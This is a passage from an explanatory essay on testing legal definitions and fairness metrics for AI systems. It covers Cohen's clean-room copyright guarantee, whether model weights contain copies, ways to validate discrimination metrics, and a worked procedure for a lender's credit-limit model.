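Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if one fixed procedure can extract works from any training set, given only a description of their ideas. A user who follows that procedure can't be to blame for the copying, because nobody could know the wording of every possible training set in advance. Near access-freeness allows tainted methods, which a meaningful guarantee has to exclude.

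The replacement uses an idea from reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a compatible product without copying a rival's can put its engineers in a "clean room", where they receive a description of what the rival's product does but never see it. Any similarity in their design is then the result of independent creation.

Cohen's definition compares a user's behaviour in two settings. In the real world, the model has learned from all the training data. In the clean room, the same user uses a model trained without a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room, their chance of copying any work missing from the training data is at most β, whichever work the developer removes. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real world.

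This covers everything the user does with the model, including sending thousands of prompts. Someone who types the description of the lighthouse poem into the clean-room model will almost never get the poem, so they are blameless. In the real world the lookup table returns the poem every time, so the training method isn't clean. Someone who pastes in the whole poem and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so they get no guarantee. Cohen proves that the definition excludes tainted methods if the same ideas can be expressed in enough sufficiently different ways.

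Cohen also proves that differentially private training meets the definition if the dataset is "golden", which means that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Removing a work then removes at most one item. Differential privacy ensures that this changes the user's chance of copying the work by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, however many prompts the user sends. Adding up the risks for the $N$ copyrighted works that the data draw on, and ignoring the allowance for rare exceptions, gives

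$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\,\beta.$$

In Cohen's example, $\varepsilon = 5$ and $N = 200{,}000$, so κ is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million, but that would put the upper limit on the risk far above 100%.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion, so the guarantee is useful only at the more optimistic end of that range. A bestselling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. Cohen suggests that such a writer could do without the model.

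The assumptions are also demanding. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and might be enough to adapt an existing model to a new task. Cohen calls a golden dataset large enough to train a major model from scratch "hopeless". Users can't check whether they are blameless. Another assumption is that people can avoid the influence of works they have seen. Cohen observes that people manage this every day, but admits "I don't have a good answer" for why they should be able to.

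A blameless person can still be liable for infringement, since American copyright law generally doesn't require fault. Cohen therefore proposes that the model's provider pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check this.

### Repair by counterexample

Vyas and colleagues proposed a definition, Cohen built models that satisfied it but clearly enabled copying, and Cohen's new definition excludes those models. Testing a definition with counterexamples requires little agreement about the law. People who disagree about when two songs are substantially similar can still agree that reciting a poem word for word is copying. A good counterexample also helps locate the fault, which here was that the original definition judged each answer separately.

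An unrealistic counterexample can disprove a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often a real model will copy. A definition that handles the known counterexamples may still fail on a new one. Cohen's repair also requires whoever prepares the data to make difficult legal judgements about which works derive from which.

Suppose a company trains a model on text that it wrote itself, then attaches a file of copyrighted novels that the model never uses. The model's answers are the same with or without the file, so it satisfies near access-freeness with $k = 0$. It can satisfy Cohen's definition too, because both definitions cover only what users obtain by prompting. Yet anyone who downloads the model gets the novels. Vyas and colleagues and Cohen set out to prevent infringing outputs, so this example doesn't refute their definitions on their own terms, but it shows that a company can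 satisfy both and still infringe copyright.

Courts have begun to consider whether an ordinary model can contain a copy in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that a Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics. The English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. American courts haven't decided the question. If a model does contain a copy, making or downloading the model can infringe even if nobody prompts it for the work, unless fair use applies.

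Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Haviv and colleagues disagree, comparing such a model to an encrypted file that nobody has the key to. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as a copy only if the work is easy to extract from it. Under that test, the two-halves method would probably protect a company that keeps its models on its own servers better than one that publishes them. In the earlier example, anyone who downloaded the two models could run the first one alone, and it would output its memorised poem half the time.

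## Ways to check a formula against its target

Cohen refuted a formula for copyright using invented models, without data about real ones. Most organisations want to know whether a formula can fail, but also how it behaves on their own applicants and whether a court would care about the number it returns. No single method is enough to answer all three questions.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
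|---|---|---|
| Legal theorem | That a conclusion about compliance follows from a stated reading of the law | That a court will accept the reading |
| Counterexample | That the formula fails in at least one case | How often real systems fail |
| Validity tests | That a measure tracks the concept badly, and often why | That a measure which passes is enough for a legal decision |
| Field pilot | How a system behaves with new people and real staff | Whether the project was acceptable in the first place |
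| Synthetic data | Whether a metric detects discrimination that a researcher planted | Whether real discrimination looks like that |
| Outside evidence | Whether an organisation's own records hide a disparity | Who deserved the job or the loan |
| Enforcement records | What evidence courts and investigators want | Whether they reached the right result |
| Asking people | What people consider fair in a described situation | What the law requires |
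| Review of many metrics | Common weaknesses in a field | Whether one particular metric works |

The cases so far relied mostly on theorems, counterexamples, validity tests and pilots, so the rest of this section mainly covers the other five methods.

### Planting discrimination in invented data

Real records seldom show which decisions were discriminatory, so they usually can't be used to check whether a metric finds those decisions. Synthetic data can, because the researchers who generate it know which decisions are discriminatory. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) uses synthetic data to test metrics for intersectional discrimination. This is discrimination people face because of a combination of characteristics, such as being a black woman, and it can't be split into a part due to race and a part due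 to sex.

They generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions. In one set, sex and race had no influence. In the others, discrimination depended on one characteristic, on both separately, only on the combination, or on both separately and the combination as well. They measure the effect of the combination from the approval rates of four subgroups:

$$\Delta = P_{\text{black women}} - P_{\text{white women}} - P_{\text{black men}} + P_{\text{white men}}.$$

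Two invented lenders show the difference.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | $\Delta$ | Demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added-up discrimination | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.29 |
| Intersectional discrimination | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | −20 points | 0.29 |

At the first lender, women lose 10 points, black applicants lose 10 points, and black women lose 20. At the second, only black women lose anything. The last column shows one of the study's metrics, 1 minus the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest, which is the same for both lenders.

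In the experiment, Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the loan decisions. All four were higher for added-up discrimination than for purely intersectional discrimination, and highest when the data contained both. Each metric also rose steadily as the researchers strengthened either kind. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high value which kind caused it.

That last result is solid, but the claim that the metrics respond more strongly to added-up discrimination is weaker. Demographic disparity depends only on the highest and lowest approval rates, so a higher value for the added-up data shows only that those data had a wider gap between the two rates. The paper also reports that the metrics were near zero when there was no discrimination, but each metric had been rescaled to make its lowest value across the five datasets zero, so the lowest-scoring dataset would have passed this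 check whether or not it contained discrimination.

Their formal definition counts discrimination as purely intersectional only if sex and race have no effect on average. But if only black women lose out, women as a whole do worse than men (60% against 70% in the table), so the case doesn't qualify. To meet the definition, the second lender would have to approve, for example, 50% of black women and white men but 70% of black men and white women. Hardly anyone means that by intersectional discrimination, so the definition seems to have the same kind of mismatch that the study examines in other formulas.

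The result of a check also depends on whose concept the metrics are supposed to match. Kanubala and Valera draw on legal and social theory, and cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* as an example of discrimination by age and sexual orientation combined. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that claim in 2016, holding that a rule that doesn't discriminate on either ground alone can't discriminate through their combination. A metric that perfectly isolated intersectional discrimination would therefore fit the theory better than it would fit that judgment.

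### Evidence from outside the records

Social scientists can measure discrimination without relying on an organisation's own data by running an audit study. They send out fictitious applications that differ only in a characteristic such as age, then compare the responses. In one study, researchers sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The CVs were otherwise comparable, so age is the likely explanation.

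Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, trained models to imitate these employers. They then tried a common remedy, which was to equalize the two age groups' callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who hadn't been called back. They compared false-positive rates to see whether this worked. A false positive is an applicant the model selected for a callback but the employer didn't.

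The original random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had a false-positive rate 3.8 percentage points higher for young applicants than for older ones. After the remedy, the rate appeared to be 3.1 points higher for older applicants. But the test data still treated the employers' discriminatory decisions as correct, so the researchers changed some of the test labels, moving callbacks from young applicants to older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Measured against these labels, the remedied model still favoured young applicants by 4.2 points. The gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which the paper's abstract reports as about 10%.

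An example from the paper shows how labels can have such a large effect. Among applicants labeled as not deserving a callback, a model calls back 30 of 100 young people and 20 of 100 older people, so its false-positive rates differ by 10 points. Then 20 more young applicants turn out not to have deserved callbacks, and the model called back 15 of them. Its false-positive rate for the young rises to 45 of 120, or 37.5%. Of the 100 older applicants, 20 turn out to have deserved callbacks, and the model called back 15 of them, so its rate for older applicants falls to 5 of 80, or about 6%. The gap is now about 31 points, although the model's decisions are the same.

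The exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because a statistical model chose which labels to change. For older applicants, the printed algorithm picks those whose chances depended least on age, which contradicts the paper's explanation. If the code does the same, the new labels are doubtful. The main comparison also lacks a corrected figure for the original model, so it doesn't show whether the remedy helped. A simpler check would compare the shares of young and old applicants the model selects, without changing any labels. Since the CVs are comparable by design, a fair model should select equal shares.

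Even without an audit study, an organisation can break down its overall results by job role or hiring stage. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports a Stanford study of 4 million job applications, which found that a tool can pass an overall bias audit while screening out black and Asian candidates for specific roles. *Applied and Filtered* examined seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency and found substantial disparities between men and women within the process, although their overall results were statistically indistinguishable.

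Equal results can also come from a tool that doesn't work. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that CV-screening software may look neutral because it is bad at judging candidates. A program that picks names at random would do well on most fairness metrics.

### What investigators and courts ask for

A sound fairness metric can still be useless as legal evidence. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* compares fairness research with 15 American enforcement actions, found in searches up to May 2025. Most fairness metrics measure only the size of a disparity, but courts also look for evidence of statistical significance and causation.

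New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after complaints that it gave women worse credit terms. The regulator used regression analysis, which can compare applicants with similar finances, and in 2021 reported no unlawful discrimination. For each complaint, the bank could also name the factors behind its decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. Comparing men's average credit limit with women's would not have shown whether women got worse terms than men with similar finances, or why the bank made each decision.

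Tenants who sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, disputed what its score measured. The score relied on credit history, although many applicants had housing vouchers that guaranteed the landlord's rent. This is an argument about content validity. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring.

Homeowners suing the insurer State Farm hope to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. They can't show this with a metric computed on only one model. Many models can be about equally accurate yet produce different disparities, but researchers lack efficient ways to search for those with smaller disparities.

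Enforcement records are useful for checking whether a metric is relevant to a question that will come up in court, but less useful for finding out what the law is. At least six of the 15 actions ended in settlements, which show what the parties would accept, not what a judge would have decided. The federal government has also turned against disparate impact since the earlier cases. The comparison itself needs checking, because it includes the claim that the Supreme Court endorsed the four-fifths rule in *Griggs*, a case decided seven years before the federal agencies adopted the rule.

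### Asking people

Fairness is an ethical idea as well as a legal one, so several researchers have asked the public which formula comes closest to it. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each question showed two imaginary algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the actual outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, software identified which of four definitions best fitted each person's answers.

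Demographic parity best matched the views of 80% of participants for crime and 73% for cancer. The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

Demographic parity may have matched participants' choices partly because it took less effort to apply. It was the only one of the four definitions they could use without looking at actual outcomes. One participant explained a choice by writing that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". To check whether effort mattered, the researchers tried a version that calculated all four disparities for participants. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 participants for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The paper calls both results majorities, which is wrong for cancer.

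Later studies got different answers. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring and awards. Americans and Japanese most often chose equal true-positive rates. The French preferred selecting the same number of people from each group, whatever the groups' sizes, and Chinese choices varied with the scenario. But only 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents, including 241 in France, got at least half of the comprehension questions right. The English questionnaire in the paper's appendix describes demographic parity and selecting equal numbers in the same words, which could explain some of the confusion if respondents saw that text.

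Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, worked with far fewer people but gave them more help. In individual sessions, 26 people without AI expertise chose metrics for a credit-rating model, and none chose demographic parity. Twenty used different metrics for different characteristics. The most common choice was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same if only one characteristic of the applicant changed. Many participants also worried about characteristics that no discrimination law mentions. For example, 15 wanted to check whether the model treated people differently based on whether they had given a telephone number.

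People's judgments of fairness also depend on what they believe caused a disparity. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, recruited mainly through university and data-science lists, to rate cancer-detection models. When participants had no reason to think that detection was harder in one racial group, they preferred equal accuracy. When separate models for the two groups differed in accuracy, they often rated a joint model that kept the difference as fairer. This preference is strange in some questions. One offers a choice between 88% accuracy for both groups and 88% for one but 78% for the other, so the equal model is worse for nobody. Perhaps people were judging which result was realistic.

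The formula people favour depends on the country, the scenario and how researchers ask the question. Surveys can still help find considerations that the designers missed, such as the telephone number. But they can't show that a formula matches anti-discrimination law, because that law protects minorities even when most people would treat them worse.

Lawyers are a better source on legal concepts, but their judgements need checking too. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, discuss using language models to grade text. They repeat a basic rule from that field, that researchers should show people can judge something reliably before using their judgement as a standard. An organisation could ask several lawyers to assess the same written cases separately, without seeing the metric. It should also allow for chance agreement, because two lawyers who each call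 80% of cases lawful at random will agree on 68% of them on average.

### Reviewing a whole field

Reviewing many metrics can reveal recurring problems that checking one would miss. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, and many used unclear or contested definitions of what they were measuring. Bean and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for benchmark designers.

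These figures describe missing evidence. A benchmark might measure the right thing even without a significance test, or fail to do so even if it meets every criterion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a more direct method, adapting tests of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks.

The chain from background concept to measurement in the 2025 position paper by Wallach and colleagues helps to locate a fault. It builds on earlier work by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a case in which researchers skipped the explicit definition. A well-known benchmark has people rate the fluency of summaries, meaning whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. Later studies compared these ratings with scores from language models. In one study, the researchers gave the model their own definition of fluency,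 and in another, the model got none. If the model's scores disagree with the human ratings, nobody can tell whether the model judged fluency badly or judged something else. More data wouldn't help until someone settled the definition.

### When optimising a metric breaks it

A metric can track its target well until someone starts optimizing for the metric itself. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it can happen by chance alone.

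Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a model, and each of them really has a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women. The test data measure each gap with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest of 100 measurements will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too low:

$$10 - 2.5 \times 3 = 2.5.$$

The team picks that version and reports a gap of 2.5 points, but the gap in use is 10 points. Using the metric to choose a version biased the reported gap, even though the metric had been accurate on average for every version.

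The other cause is a shortcut that changes the metric without fixing the underlying problem. Deleting rejected older applicants equalised the callback rates in Sariola and colleagues' training data, but the remaining data still reflected employers' preference for younger applicants, and the models learned it.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a tool that sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalise a fairness metric. Across eight evaluations, the tool reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap started below 5 points. Each of the five failures with large gaps reversed when the tool either ignored very small groups or set its cutoffs on data that the model hadn't trained on. This suggests the tool had often been fitting noise. Four cases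 are too few to say much about small gaps.

A team can test for a loss of validity by holding back a dataset and a second measure of the same concept. The dataset, which nobody uses for tuning, exposes gains that came from chance. The second measure, which the developers never see, could be responses to paired fictitious applications. If the metric keeps improving while the second measure stalls or gets worse, the metric no longer tracks the concept. The team should also check that the gap between men and women didn't close just because the model refused more men.

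A metric can also drift after launch. Narla proposes keeping a running total that grows by the excess whenever the gap is above 11 points, and triggering an alert when the total passes 10. If the gap is 14 points every month, the total rises by 3 a month and triggers an alert in the fourth month. This catches modest problems that persist, though Narla has tried it only on simulated changes. It can't detect when the metric itself stops being valid, so the hidden measure needs to be repeated too.

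### Checking a concept that people dispute

These checks seem to require a right answer to compare the formula with. A critic might say that if people disagree about what fairness is, there is no right answer, and calling a fairness metric valid or invalid just expresses a preference.

People who disagree about what fairness requires usually still agree about some cases. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS, but presumably both would have condemned a score that added two points for being black, so both would have reason to reject a formula that approves such a score. Critics can also check a system against its stated aim, even if they would choose a different one. For example, a lender may say that it treats people with the same risk of default alike, and its critics can test whether it does. Some evidence avoids the dispute, as when an audit study shows that employers respond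 to age without anyone having to decide who deserved the job.

Even with these replies, there may be a wide range of cases between the clear ones where no check can show whether the formula is right. A person has to decide those cases and give reasons. Agreement about the clear cases can also be wrong, or change. Before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on insurance premiums, many insurers would have said that pricing based on accurate actuarial differences between men and women was clearly lawful.

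### A procedure for a credit-limit model

A hypothetical lender issues credit cards in an EU country. Its model sets each customer's limit using income, working hours, debts and payment history, but not sex. As a check, the lender proposes dividing women's average limit by men's and investigating if the ratio is below 0.9.

1. Fix the jurisdiction and the concept. For goods and services, the EU directives cover sex and ethnic origin. The lender starts with sex discrimination, direct and indirect, and assumes for simplicity that national law adds nothing. It writes down the date and the purpose of the ratio, which is to prompt an investigation and not to decide whether the model is lawful.

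2. List clear violations and clear non-violations. Several lawyers do this separately, before anyone calculates a ratio, and the lender keeps only the cases on which they agree.

3. Run the formula on the list. In the table, everyone gets €6,000 unless the case says otherwise.

| Case | Lawyers' answer | Women's average | Men's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender halves every woman's limit | Violation | €3,000 | €6,000 | 0.50 |
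| It halves part-timers' limits for no good reason (40% of women and 10% of men work part-time) | Violation | €4,800 | €5,700 | 0.84 |
| It gives €3,000 to the fifth of women who have taken maternity leave, and €6,750 to the rest | Violation | €6,000 | €6,000 | 1.00 |
| It gives people the limit they ask for, and women ask for less | No violation | €4,800 | €6,000 | 0.80 |
| It gives everyone the same limit | No violation | €6,000 | €6,000 | 1.00 |

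The ratio raises a false alarm when women ask for less, which wastes a little of the lender's time. Missing the penalty for maternity leave is worse. The lender doesn't record maternity leave, so it also tests the model on pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the dip in earnings that such leave causes.

4. Test validity. The average limit leaves out people whom the lender refuses. If it accepts 90 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women, and gives each of them €6,000, the ratio among customers is 1.00. Counting a refusal as a limit of zero lowers it to 0.78, so the lender changes the formula. It then plants some discrimination in invented data, cutting part-time women's limits by 15% but leaving part-time men's alone. The ratio is 0.94 and raises no alarm. Comparing part-time women with part-time men gives 0.85, so the lender adds that comparison too. The developers may see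 the ratio while they tune the model, but not the paired applications.

5. Pilot the model. At first it runs alongside the existing process on new applicants and sets nobody's limit. If limits typically vary by about €3,000 around the average, a pilot with 200 men and 200 women has a margin of error of about €590, or a tenth of the average limit. The lender couldn't tell a ratio of 0.9 from equality. With 2,000 of each, the margin is about €190.

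6. Record what is left to judgement. The threshold of 0.9 has no basis in law, and the record should say so. A harder question is whether the lender can justify using working hours when it already knows people's income. That depends on how much working hours improve the prediction of repayment, and on how women's limits would change without them. The lender names the person who decided and gives the reasons, so that a regulator or a customer can dispute them.

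7. Set triggers for review. Monitoring the ratio can reveal a change in the customers or the model, but not a change in the law. The lender therefore makes somebody responsible for reopening the file when a court rules on discrimination in financial services, when a legislature protects another characteristic, or when the lender enters a new country. That person gives the lawyers the old list of cases again. If any of their answers has changed, the lender knows which part of the formula to rebuild.
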